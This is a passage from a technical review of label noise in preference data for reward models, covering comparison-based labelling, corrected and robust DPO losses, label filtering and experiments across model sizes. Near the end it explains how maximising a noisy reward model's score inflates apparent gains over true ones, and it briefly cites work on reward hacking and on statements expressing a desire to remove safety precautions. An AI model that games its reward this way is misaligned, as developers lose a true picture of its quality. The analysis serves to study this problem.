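More label noise helps the two-stage method, as the condition predicts. But at the observed crossover points, the noise variance was 4 to 12 times what the condition requires when its constants are ignored, so the condition is a poor guide to whether a particular project should use comparisons. The simulation covered values of κ up to 0.95. Above the crossover points, the lasso alone usually had the smaller error. More expert evaluators raised the crossover point, while more relevant features lowered it.

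To see what κ might be for real people, Cao and Bayati ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One group estimated the number of dots in a square. The other group saw two numbers, such as 55 and 35 for a square with 32 dots, and chose the one they thought was closer to the true count. Cao and Bayati collected 500 answers over 50 tasks.

The average estimate of κ was 0.33, well below 1, but its standard error was about 0.25. The direct estimates had a standard deviation of 29.7 dots, nearly the number of dots in the paper's examples. Some participants were probably guessing wildly, and taking a median or discarding extreme answers might have made the direct estimates much more useful. The comparisons were also unreliable. According to the fitted curve, people would choose correctly only 57 per cent of the time when the midpoint between the two numbers was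 ten dots from the truth, and 53 per cent when it was one dot away.

The researchers used the estimates to simulate bisection rather than running it with participants, because choosing each question after seeing the previous answers would have been difficult and expensive. With equal numbers of answers, the two-stage method's median error was 45 per cent of the direct labels' when the target precision was 4.3 per cent, and 16 per cent when it was 0.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that one comparison was worth roughly 5 to 40 direct estimates. The upper figure depends on extrapolation, because people chose between whole numbers and 0.3 per cent of a few dozen dots is less than one dot.

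### Predicting Kickstarter campaigns

The current version of the paper adds a test on real data, using 9,828 features to predict how much money campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise relative to their goals. With a budget of N questions, the lasso alone received N labels, while the two-stage method received 0.9N labels and 0.1N comparisons. A simulated evaluator made the comparisons using a lasso fitted to 56,818 campaigns, so it had far more information than the labels in the budget provided.

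Cao and Bayati also tested whether the gains came from active selection. They chose comparisons passively, without regard to earlier answers, and fitted them with *direct preference optimisation*. This method comes from language-model training and here amounts to logistic regression with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. They then fitted the actively chosen pairs in the same way. The table shows R², the share of variation in new campaigns that each model explained, averaged over 30 runs with a very accurate evaluator.

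| Questions (N) | Labels only | Active comparisons | Passive comparisons | Active pairs, passive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | −0.019 | 0.042 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.067 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.183 |

Active comparisons were better than passive ones at every budget. They clearly improved on labels alone only at 100 and 150 questions, and were slightly worse than labels alone from 300 on. The last column shows that the value of a pair depends on the fitting method. From 200 questions on, the passive fit did better with its own pairs than with the active ones. Bisection uses several consecutive questions on one direction, which suits a search along that direction but gives poor coverage for fitting all the weights jointly.

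Careful selection of questions can partly make up for an evaluator's lack of expertise. With a much noisier evaluator (γ = 0.25 instead of 0.01), the gain at 100 questions fell only from 0.071 to 0.069. The method showed the evaluator the campaigns whose predictions changed most between the two candidates, which made the better candidate easier to recognise.

The experiment provides less evidence about setting each weight separately. With 100 questions, the lasso kept 30 features on average, and ten comparisons can't determine 30 weights one by one. The method instead moved many weights together in a chosen direction and used bisection to set the distance.

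The cost accounting also favours comparisons. Cao and Bayati call it conservative because a comparison is usually cheaper than a label, but each of these comparisons covered eight campaigns, with two predictions for each. If judging one campaign costs as much as one label, the 90 labels and ten comparisons cost as much as 170 labels. Using 170 labels alone would give an R² of about 0.08, compared with 0.062 for the two-stage method, so the method's advantage would disappear. If a comparison costs c times as much as a label, the noise variance required by the theoretical condition also rises by a factor of c.

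The pattern was similar when language models replaced the simulated evaluator. Comparisons by Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 raised R² by 0.06 to 0.09 with 100 questions but lowered it by 0.04 to 0.14 with 500. Haiku did worst. Its accuracy fell from 59 per cent with 100 questions to 52 per cent with 300 or more, and this drop fits the assumption that choices become harder as both candidates improve.

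Cao and Bayati regard the disappearance of the gain at larger budgets as support for their condition. This support is weak. For any κ below 1, the condition becomes easier to meet as the permitted error shrinks, but in the experiment comparisons helped when the models were inaccurate and stopped helping as the models improved. This may be because real evaluators have limited knowledge, whereas the theory assumes that people can recognise the true model, however slowly.

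### Finding the features and asking answerable questions

The second stage can only adjust features that the lasso kept in the first stage. Extra comparisons can move an irrelevant feature's weight towards zero, but they cannot recover a relevant feature that the lasso dropped. Cao and Bayati therefore recommend a mild penalty that keeps too many features rather than too few. This works less well when preferences depend on many weak features, because each feature kept needs its own search.

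The number of labels needed to find the features is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the smallest relevant weight. The noise that makes comparisons attractive therefore also increases the number of labels the first stage needs. The theorem's constants are also large. With a noise standard deviation of 1, a smallest weight of 0.5 and ideal, unrelated features, it requires about 9,200 labels to find ten features among 100. With that many labels, ordinary least squares on all 100 features would have a typical error of about 0.1 in the whole weight vector, leaving little for comparisons to improve.

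One of the paper's examples of the danger of noise is also doubtful. In it, a weight of −0.5 came out as +0.47 after training on 2,000 cases with 1,000 features. The stated standard deviations are 100 for the features and 200 for the noise. With those values, even plain least squares would typically be wrong by only about 0.06, so one of the printed settings is probably a mistake. Noise can reverse the sign of a weight, but here it would have to be much larger relative to the features.

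People can't judge a weight directly, and few real cases depend on only one feature. Cao and Bayati therefore choose s cases whose features differ enough to determine all the weights. They use bisection to find the right prediction for each case, then solve the resulting s equations. If the cases are too similar, errors in the predictions cause larger errors in the weights. Suppose one case has feature values of 1 and 0, and another has 1 and 0.1. The second weight is then ten times the difference between the two predictions, so any error in that difference is also multiplied by ten. If κ is 1, making up for this takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

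Applying the method to reward models raises a further problem, because people must be able to tell which of two predictions is closer to the truth. They can do this for a price or a number of dots, but a reward score has no natural unit or zero point, so they have no basis for deciding whether an answer deserves 4.2 or 3.2. Developers could instead ask whether 70 or 90 per cent of people would prefer one answer to another. This question has a true answer, but few annotators are likely to know it precisely enough for κ to be low.

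## Correcting for wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong however carefully developers choose the pairs, but developers can change the loss to limit the damage. This correction can remove bias, such as the way accidentally flipped labels shrink the scores in a plain Bradley-Terry fit. It can't restore the information that flips destroy, and it depends on assumptions about which labels are likely to be wrong.

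### Flips at a known rate

Let ℓ(z) = −log F(z) be the ordinary loss on a comparison, where z is the fitted score difference in favour of the chosen answer. If flips occur at a known rate h, we can look for a corrected loss L that equals the ordinary loss on average:

(1 − h)L(z) + hL(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same equation must hold with z and −z exchanged. Solving the two together gives

L(z) = ((1 − h)ℓ(z) − hℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2h).

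Natarajan and colleagues introduced this unbiased loss for classification in 2013, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. For the Bradley-Terry model, ℓ(−z) equals ℓ(z) + z, so the formula simplifies to

L(z) = ℓ(z) − hz/(1 − 2h).

The extra term rewards a wider score gap on every recorded choice, by just enough to offset the shrinkage.

*Label smoothing* is a more common remedy. It replaces a label of 1 with 1 − h, which gives the loss

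(1 − h)ℓ(z) + hℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + hz.

This extra term has the opposite sign. On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping a further share h of the labels, so it adds to the shrinkage. For pairs that differ only in correctness, with a true weight of 4 and a flip rate of 0.05, the plain fit converges to 2.65, the smoothed fit to 2.1 and the corrected fit to 4.

The two answers about the South African president, whose scores differ by 4.2, illustrate how the losses work. The table shows how strongly one label moves the weights towards the recorded choice when the weights are already right and the flip rate is 0.1. The last row is for the likelihood that includes h.

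| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average effect on the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.015 | 0.985 | −0.097 |
| Label smoothing | −0.085 | 0.885 | −0.175 |
| Corrected loss | 0.140 | 1.110 | 0 |
| Likelihood with h | 0.013 | 0.104 | 0 |

With either the corrected loss or the likelihood with h, the true weights remain the best fit on average. The likelihood reduces the influence of surprising labels. The corrected loss gives a flipped label more influence than the uncorrected loss does, and relies on many correct labels to cancel its effect. But the corrected loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum when the scores are linear in the weights.

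### Robust direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer as

c log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on these scores. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan replaced it with the corrected loss.

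The correction removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. For a nearly equal pair, each label moves the weights with a strength of 1/2 under the plain loss and 1/2 + h/(1 − 2h) = 1/(2(1 − 2h)) under the corrected one. Random errors in the labels therefore have 1/(1 − 2h) times as much influence. The added term is linear in z, so the loss has the same curvature as before and does nothing to dampen them. The typical error in the weights is then of order

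√(d/n) / (1 − 2h),

and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's guarantee for robust DPO has the same form. Squaring it gives the product of noise and dimension that, according to the results on label privacy, no method can avoid.

The correction also needs enough labels in each direction. In the earlier example of ten pairs that differ only in correctness, the plain fit has no finite weight if all ten choices are correct, which happens in 30 per cent of such datasets at a flip rate of 0.1. The corrected fit has no finite weight if nine or ten choices are correct, which happens in 68 per cent. In a model that can fit every label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the scores grow, so developers need a penalty or early stopping. Label smoothing is safer here because it stops each score gap at log((1 − h)/h), or 2.2 for a flip rate of 0.1. However, when a label is flipped, the model still learns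 a gap of 2.2 in favour of the wrong answer.

Developers rarely know the flip rate h exactly. In the earlier example of 200 pairs labelled twice, the estimate was 0.25, with a range from 0.19 to 0.33. If the true rate is 0.25, correcting with 0.19 makes the score differences of close pairs 19 per cent too small, and correcting with 0.33 makes them 47 per cent too large. At the true rate, the better answer in a very clear pair gets 75 per cent of the labels. A flip rate of 0.33 allows at most 67 per cent, so the corrected loss again has no finite minimum for that pair.

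### Wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the need for a flip rate by treating wrong labels as outliers. They give each pair its own offset δᵢ, so that the recorded choice has probability F(zᵢ + δᵢ), and minimise

−(1/n) Σ log F(zᵢ + δᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ |δᵢ|.

A positive offset accounts for a surprising label without changing the scores. The penalty is the ℓ1 penalty from sparse fits, applied to labels instead of features, so most offsets stay at zero. For given scores, the best offset is

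δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − zᵢ, 0).

The method limits how strongly any single label can move the weights. If a label's strength would exceed λ, its offset becomes positive and reduces the strength to exactly λ. With λ = 0.5, a flipped label on the South African pair has a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.985.

The cap also applies to labels from people who genuinely preferred the worse answer. If the true weight on correctness is 4 and nobody flips a label by accident, the fit with λ = 0.5 converges to 4.7, because it discounts the few genuine preferences for the worse answer that show the weight is no larger. With a flip rate of 0.05, it converges to 3.3, which is closer to 4 than the plain fit's 2.65. The offsets reduce the damage from flips, but they do not recover the scale of the scores.

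Bukharin and colleagues' theorem covers a setting in which every answer has its own score. If d is the number of scores and m is the number of labels with a nonzero true offset, the squared error is at most

(4/γ²) × (4m/n + Cd/n),

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range. The error approaches zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If m is no larger than d, the bound has the same order as with clean labels. This condition is easier to meet in a model with many parameters, but only because the error from the parameters is already large.

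A constant flip rate violates the condition, since m is then hn and the first part of the bound stays at 16h/γ² however many labels the developers collect. For a flip rate of 0.05, this is at least 12.8, because γ is at most one quarter. The theorem also does not show that the offsets help. In the notation above, it sets λ to 1, but no label can move the weights with a strength above 1, so every fitted offset is zero. The guarantee therefore applies equally to plain maximum likelihood.

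The experiments are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on artificial comparisons with three kinds of error: random labels on close pairs, labels that gave too much weight to the end of a clip, and wrong labels on the clearest pairs. The offsets improved the average result in nearly every setting. But when a quarter of the labels were wrong, all on the clearest pairs, robots trained with offsets earned only 16 to 26 per cent of the reward they could earn when trained on the true reward. Without offsets, they earned 8 to 21 per cent.

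The researchers also added offsets to DPO for Llama-2 7B, using human comparisons with no added noise. Claude 3 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 64.1 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF dialogues, up from 59.9 per cent with plain DPO, and 62.1 per cent of the time on summaries, up from 57.7 per cent. Each task had 800 test prompts, so chance could account for part of these gains. The method also did better than plain DPO when the researchers flipped some labels at random.

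1.2 per cent of the dialogue pairs received an offset, compared with 10.8 per cent of the summary pairs. Other methods flagged 25 to 39 per cent of HH-RLHF, far above the dialogue share, so such figures depend heavily on the method.

### Filtering by loss or disagreement

A simpler approach is to remove suspect labels. RIME (2024), a method for reinforcement learning from noisy preferences, uses the loss during training to identify labels that are probably correct. Some other filters train two networks, using each to select examples for the other, while others remove labels on which the model's predictions keep changing. These methods rely on networks learning the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels.

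The signal becomes weaker as the number of parameters approaches the number of labels. In least squares, a large error e in one rating pulls the fit towards that rating. On average, only (1 − d/n)e remains visible as a gap between the rating and the prediction, while ordinary noise leaves gaps with a standard deviation of about s√(1 − d/n). The error therefore stands out by

(e/s) √(1 − d/n)

standard deviations. With 1,000 ratings, an error five times the usual noise stands out by about 5 standard deviations if there are 20 weights, but by only 1.6 if there are 900. If the model can fit every rating, nothing remains to be seen.

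Checking each label against a model that was not trained on it, as Cleanlab does, doesn't solve the problem. The gap between a wrong rating and the model's prediction is then larger, but so are the model's errors, and with 900 weights the wrong rating still stands out by only 1.6 standard deviations. In the earlier example where the noise and the true scores both had a variance of 1, the best ridge penalty on the weights raises this to about 4 standard deviations. Filters therefore need a model that generalises well, which is hardest to obtain when labels are scarce.

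Filtering can also remove honest minority choices. Suppose 55 of 100 people choose an answer with a caveat and 45 choose the same answer without it. A filter that removed all 45 minority choices would leave a unanimous vote, and the weight on the caveat would have no finite estimate. A filter that removed only some of them would still make the preference look stronger than it is.

Bukharin and colleagues tested a filtering method that trains a DPO model on all the data, keeps only the pairs in which the model scores the recorded choice higher by a large enough margin, and trains again on those pairs. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 57.7 to 62.6 per cent, about as much as the offsets did. On dialogues, it lowered the rate from 59.9 to 55.1 per cent. The method also took twice as much computation as the offsets.

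### Flips that depend on the pair

When flip rates differ between pairs, correcting with the average rate can leave some weights too low and others too high. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a flip probability hᵢ for each pair with a small logistic model. Its inputs are the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and scores. They fit the likelihood that includes flips, with hᵢ in place of a constant h, and alternate between training the flip model and the language model. A label has no effect if hᵢ is one half, and counts as evidence for the other answer if hᵢ is higher.

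The labels alone can't determine both parts of this model. Replacing every hᵢ with 1 − hᵢ and reversing the sign of every score leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so a solution in which most labels are right can fit as well as one in which most labels are wrong and all scores are reversed. Training therefore needs a good starting point to reach the right solution. In one test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 98.6 per cent with a warm-up phase that fitted the flip model first and 85.0 per cent without it.

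The theory does not resolve this difficulty. One theorem guarantees the right scores in the limit if the flip probabilities are correct, and another guarantees that the flip model converges rapidly if the scores are already correct. Neither covers the case in which developers have to learn both the scores and the flip probabilities.

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. Xu and colleagues flipped part of the training labels and measured the share of unaltered test pairs that each method ranked correctly:

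| Model and share flipped | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Pair-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

With the pair-dependent loss, doubling the share of flipped labels did not reduce accuracy. This was possible only because the flips followed a rule. The researchers calculated a flip probability for each pair with a logistic model of the same kind as the flip model they fitted, then flipped every pair for which it exceeded 0.8. Anyone who knew this rule could reverse the flips and lose no information, whereas random flips at a rate of 0.4 destroy 96 per cent of the information in a close comparison. The fitted flip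 model used only the length features, so it did not match the rule exactly, but its predictions came close to the true flips.

The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a regular pattern of errors, but not how much it helps when people's mistakes are only partly predictable. The same flips are a hard test for the corrected loss, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to content. At an assumed flip rate of 0.4, every label, including the flipped ones, moves the weights with a strength of at least 2. This may be why the corrected loss fell below 50 per cent.

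With the original UltraFeedback labels, the pair-dependent loss raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B by almost five points over plain DPO. But the model's answers were no better, with win rates against the starting model of 66.9 and 67.0 per cent for the two losses.

### Comparing labels with those of similar answers

Pan and colleagues use *optimal transport*, a method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Their reward model scores single answers. One set consists of the recorded labels and the other of the model's predictions, and the cost of matching label i to prediction j is

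(distance between answers i and j)² + (loss of prediction j on label i).

Pan and colleagues measure the distance between answers using a language model's fixed features. A label matches well if the model gives similar answers a score that agrees with it. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match every label, but they match only a share equal to one minus the estimated noise rate, which leaves out the labels that match worst. They then train the model on the matches. The procedure filters labels by judging each one against similar answers as well as its own.

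Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the case, but they tested the method on artificial flips at fixed rates. They converted ratings into positive and negative labels and flipped 5 to 20 per cent of each class, regardless of content. On top of fixed features, they trained a small network with three layers. The table shows R², the share of variation in the unflipped test labels that each model explained, with a flip rate of 0.2:

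| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Loss correction with estimated flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Best other method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Optimal transport | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

An existing method gave most of the same improvement over no correction. R² also depends on both the ranking and the scale of the predictions. A model that could identify the true label of every answer but had learned the flip rate of 0.2 would predict 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, which would lower its R². The gains appeared with features from language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only the small network in each case.

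The method has a proven bound on its error with respect to the true labels, but only for the answers that the filter keeps. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and obeys the triangle inequality, and the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments does not meet these conditions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, because similar answers then have similarly wrong labels.

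### Limiting what the scores can use

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the scores so that wrong labels are harder to fit, instead of modelling the flips. A language model turns each answer into a list of non-negative factors, and the score is a sum of these factors with non-negative weights. The factors and weights are random variables with a prior that favours values near zero. Training balances the fit to the comparisons against the distance from this prior. If most factors are inactive, the score has fewer directions in which to fit wrong labels, much as in a sparse fit.

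Duan and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on 40,000 comparisons. Without added noise, accuracy on new pairs was 68.8 per cent with a plain Bradley-Terry fit, 68.5 per cent with label smoothing and 74.2 per cent with their method. With 400,000 comparisons, the gain over the plain fit was similar, from 72.1 to 77.0 per cent. The gain was smaller for stronger models. An existing reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 93.1 to 93.6 per cent on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs.

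The researchers then added noise to the 40,000 comparisons at rates from 10 to 40 per cent. At the highest rate, their method improved on the plain fit by up to 16.7 per cent and performed about as well as the plain fit did at 10 to 20 per cent. These tests used only the 2-billion-parameter model. It is also unclear how much the prior contributes, because the best results gave it a weight of only 0.00001 and the method beat the plain fit even with extreme values. The non-negative factors may account for much of the gain.

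The method also made the scores less dependent on length, which is useful only if length misled the annotators. On test pairs designed so that the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

### Errors that most people share

None of these methods can correct a systematic error that most annotators share. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer a fluent falsehood to a clumsy but correct answer. The corrected loss treats the other 30 per cent of labels as random flips, and so widens the gap in favour of the falsehood. A filter removes those same labels, which are the correct ones, because the model gives them a low probability. Collecting more labels with the same bias makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

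Estimating a flip probability for each pair doesn't necessarily help either. The flip model of Xu and colleagues uses inputs that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so they include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. The model can learn that people make more mistakes when lengths differ, but it can't represent a tendency to choose the longer answer. Adding an input for which answer is longer would not be enough, because it's impossible to distinguish this bias from a genuine preference for longer answers from labels alone.

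An independent review by experts can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose experts examine 400 labelled pairs and judge the shorter answer better in half of them. If the annotators chose wrongly in 35 per cent of those pairs but in only 10 per cent of the pairs where the longer answer was better, they favour longer answers by about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8. Developers could then correct the labels in each group using that group's flip rate, provided that the experts do not share the annotators' bias.

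## Experiments on language models, and what optimisation does to the error

Testing whether label noise does more damage in larger models requires training models of several sizes while varying both the number of comparisons and the flip rate. Published experiments on language models usually vary only one or two of these. Most also measure how well a model ranks existing answers. But developers then train a language model to maximise the score, which makes errors in the score more harmful.

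### Adding noise on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the noise and kept the model size fixed. They replaced human annotators with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, so they knew the right label for every pair. They corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels by flipping them at random, drawing them from Bradley-Terry probabilities, or adding normally distributed errors to the reward model's scores. They then trained T5-Large, a small and now old language model, with DPO on summaries and dialogues, and used the reward model to compare its answers with those of the starting model.

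Below a noise rate of 30 per cent, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though the trained model still won more than half the time at 45 per cent. This pattern fits the information formula for flipped labels. Raising the flip rate from 0.05 to 0.15 removes 40 per cent of the information in a close comparison, whereas raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 removes 89 per cent. The three kinds of noise did about the same harm at the same rate.

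Increasing DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help. This may be because the penalty mainly sets how far the language model moves for a given score difference, and does not stop the scores from fitting wrong labels. High rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results worse. Keeping only pairs with a large score difference helped against Bradley-Terry and normally distributed noise, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, which are equally common among clear and close pairs. But the filter used score differences from the model that supplied the correct labels. Developers have no such model, so a real filter would probably do less well.

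### Well-separated data

The guarantee that Im and Li give for training that stops early, mentioned above, depends on features that form two tight clusters. In their model, every judgement is a choice between the same two short replies, such as agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and each cluster contains the statements that call for one of the replies. Let a measure how tightly packed each cluster is. In the version that Im and Li published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they prove that if

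h ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + a)/a) × √(log n / n),

then with high probability the model gets at most a share

c × e^(−da² / (5(2 + a)))

of new cases wrong. Here c is a constant, and C depends on the angle between the clusters and on how long training lasts.

The bound on the error does not contain the flip rate h, because averaging over many statements recovers the direction that separates the clusters as long as h stays below the limit. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(a²(1 − 2h)²), up to logarithmic factors, so flips increase it as they do in the ordinary estimation bounds. The error depends strongly on how tight the clusters are. With 512 features, the exponential factor is 0.47 for a = 1/8 and 0.00004 for a = 1/2.

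Im and Li also show that the expected error rises almost linearly as h approaches one half. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.6 is the same as reversing every label and then flipping at a rate of 0.4, so the error curve is symmetric around the point where both the flip rate and the error are one half.

The full conditions of the theorem are too strict for real data. One requires the directions of the two clusters to be at least about 157 degrees apart. Another allows such a wide angle only with enough labels, and the two conditions can both be met only with more than 26 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, feature vectors for the statements that Im and Li used are about 140 long, while the centres of the two clusters are only 5 apart for one type of statement and 18 for another. If these figures are on the same scale, the directions differ by about 2 and 8 degrees. The theorem therefore suggests what to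 look for in an experiment but does not guarantee the result.

The experiments show the predicted pattern. On artificial data with 512 features, Im and Li varied the flip rate, the tightness of the clusters and the number of labels (200 to 2,000). With tighter clusters or more labels, accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates. They did not vary the number of features, d, so the experiments do not test the claim that the error falls exponentially with d.

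They then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets of statements that express a behaviour or its opposite. One concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate but can predict each other. The trade statements were better separated, and accuracy on them withstood more noise.

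Repeating the same tests on two other models is the closest these experiments come to varying noise and size together. Llama-3.2-3B separated the statements least and was the least robust, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated them most and was the most robust. The larger models thus suffered less from noise, although parameter count alone would suggest the opposite. But the 3B model also belongs to a different release, so size is not the only difference. The base and instruction-tuned 8B models differed despite having the same number of parameters, so at least part of the effect comes from the quality of the features.

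### Millions of noisy votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models and more data can make up for imperfect labels. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs in a single pass. They varied the number of comparisons and the model size but did not control the noise in the votes.

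The results depended on what the test measured. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size when the test used answers with deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors. The 1.5B model did not improve on any test with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, while the 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 72B model improved on all. More votes did not reduce the loss for any model on tests of human or AI preference, and sometimes increased it.

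The researchers suspect that voters and test annotators want different things. Early in training, the 7B and 72B models relied on length more than the votes justified, and more data reduced this excess. Almost from the start, the model chose correctly in 82 per cent of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer. Its accuracy on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one began at 57 per cent and rose with the logarithm of the number of votes. More data can therefore correct a model that exaggerates the voters' preference for length, but it cannot make the voters' preferences match other people's. After Wang and colleagues statistically removed the influence of length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three preference tests, but more votes still did not help.

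The votes were more useful as preparation for training on better labels. The table shows the accuracy of 72B models on three tests after training on one of three preference datasets, without and with prior training on the votes.

| Preference dataset | Mathematics | Coding | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 69.9 → 77.2% | 60.8 → 69.3% | 64.8 → 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 72.8 → 78.2% | 67.3 → 70.2% | 65.1 → 66.9% |
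| RLHFlow (800,000) | 79.4 → 83.0% | 72.2 → 73.5% | 68.1 → 68.9% |

Prior training helped most when better labels were scarce. But 15 million votes and 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs together gave lower accuracy on all three tests than the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs alone. Accuracy also depended on the source of the votes. With a 7B model and 800,000 pairs from each site, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4 per cent for StackExchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

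### Volume with quality control

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, increased both the quantity and quality of the labels. They collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels under a strict protocol, using search engines for factual claims and running code. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs that it ranked wrongly, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using human decisions on comparable pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered and relabelled the rest without human help.

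The resulting models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their average scores across seven benchmarks were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 |
| Best earlier open model in the comparison, 70B | 73.8 |

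Larger models did better with the same training data, and the new 1.7B model did better than an earlier one 40 times its size. Better base models may account for some of the improvement over earlier models. Liu and colleagues tested parts of the data and report that both the scale of the data and its careful selection contributed. They also compared an earlier 27B reward model with several modified versions, and every version with a different loss had a lower average score than the original. That comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that changing the loss is no substitute for better data. The automatic stage has the same weakness as other filters, since it cannot remove an error that the reward models and language models share.

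None of these experiments isolates the combined effect of noise and size:

| Experiment | Noise | Number of comparisons | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5 to 50% | Fixed, except when filtering | Fixed |
| Im and Li, artificial data | 0 to 50% | 200 to 2,000 | Fixed |
| Im and Li, Llama models | 0 to 50% | Fixed for each behaviour | 3B and 8B, from different releases |
| Wang and colleagues | Unknown | Up to 15 million | 1.5B to 72B |
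| Liu and colleagues | Unknown, reduced by selection | 26 million in the final set | 0.6B to 8B |

### Why maximising the score makes errors worse

A reward model's errors can average zero over all answers and still be positive on average among the highest-scoring ones, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. Suppose true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, both with a standard deviation of 1. If developers generate 100 answers and pick the one the reward model scores highest, its reward model score will be about 3.5 above the average. Its true score will be only about 1.8 above the average, whereas the true score of the best answer would be about 2.5 above.

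Reinforcement learning searches more widely, but a linear model shows the same effect. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the developers limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the new model than under the old one. With a divergence budget of K, training can shift the average features by a distance of √(2K) in any direction. Moving along the true weights w gives the largest true gain, √(2K)‖w‖. Moving along the fitted weights ŵ gives

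√(2K) × (w·ŵ)/‖ŵ‖.

Let ŵ = w + e, where e is an independent random error whose squared length is r times that of w. In a space with many dimensions, e is almost perpendicular to w. The fitted vector is then about √(1 + r) times as long as the true one, and the language model achieves a share

1/√(1 + r)

of the attainable gain. This is 71 per cent for r = 1 and 32 per cent for r = 9. The fitted score meanwhile rises by √(1 + r) times the attainable gain, or 141 and 316 per cent of it. Developers who watched only the fitted score would see a larger improvement from the worse reward model.

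For numerical ratings, the earlier formula for the error on new answers gives, on average,

r = s²d / ((n − d − 1)‖w‖²).

With 1,000 ratings and true scores with a variance of 1, the share of the gain is approximately:

| Parameters (d) | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 83% |
| 500 | 71% | 45% |
| 900 | 31% | 16% |

The additional noise costs the smallest model about an eighth of its gain and the largest about half. For comparisons between nearly equal answers, r is about

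4d / (n(1 − 2h)²V),

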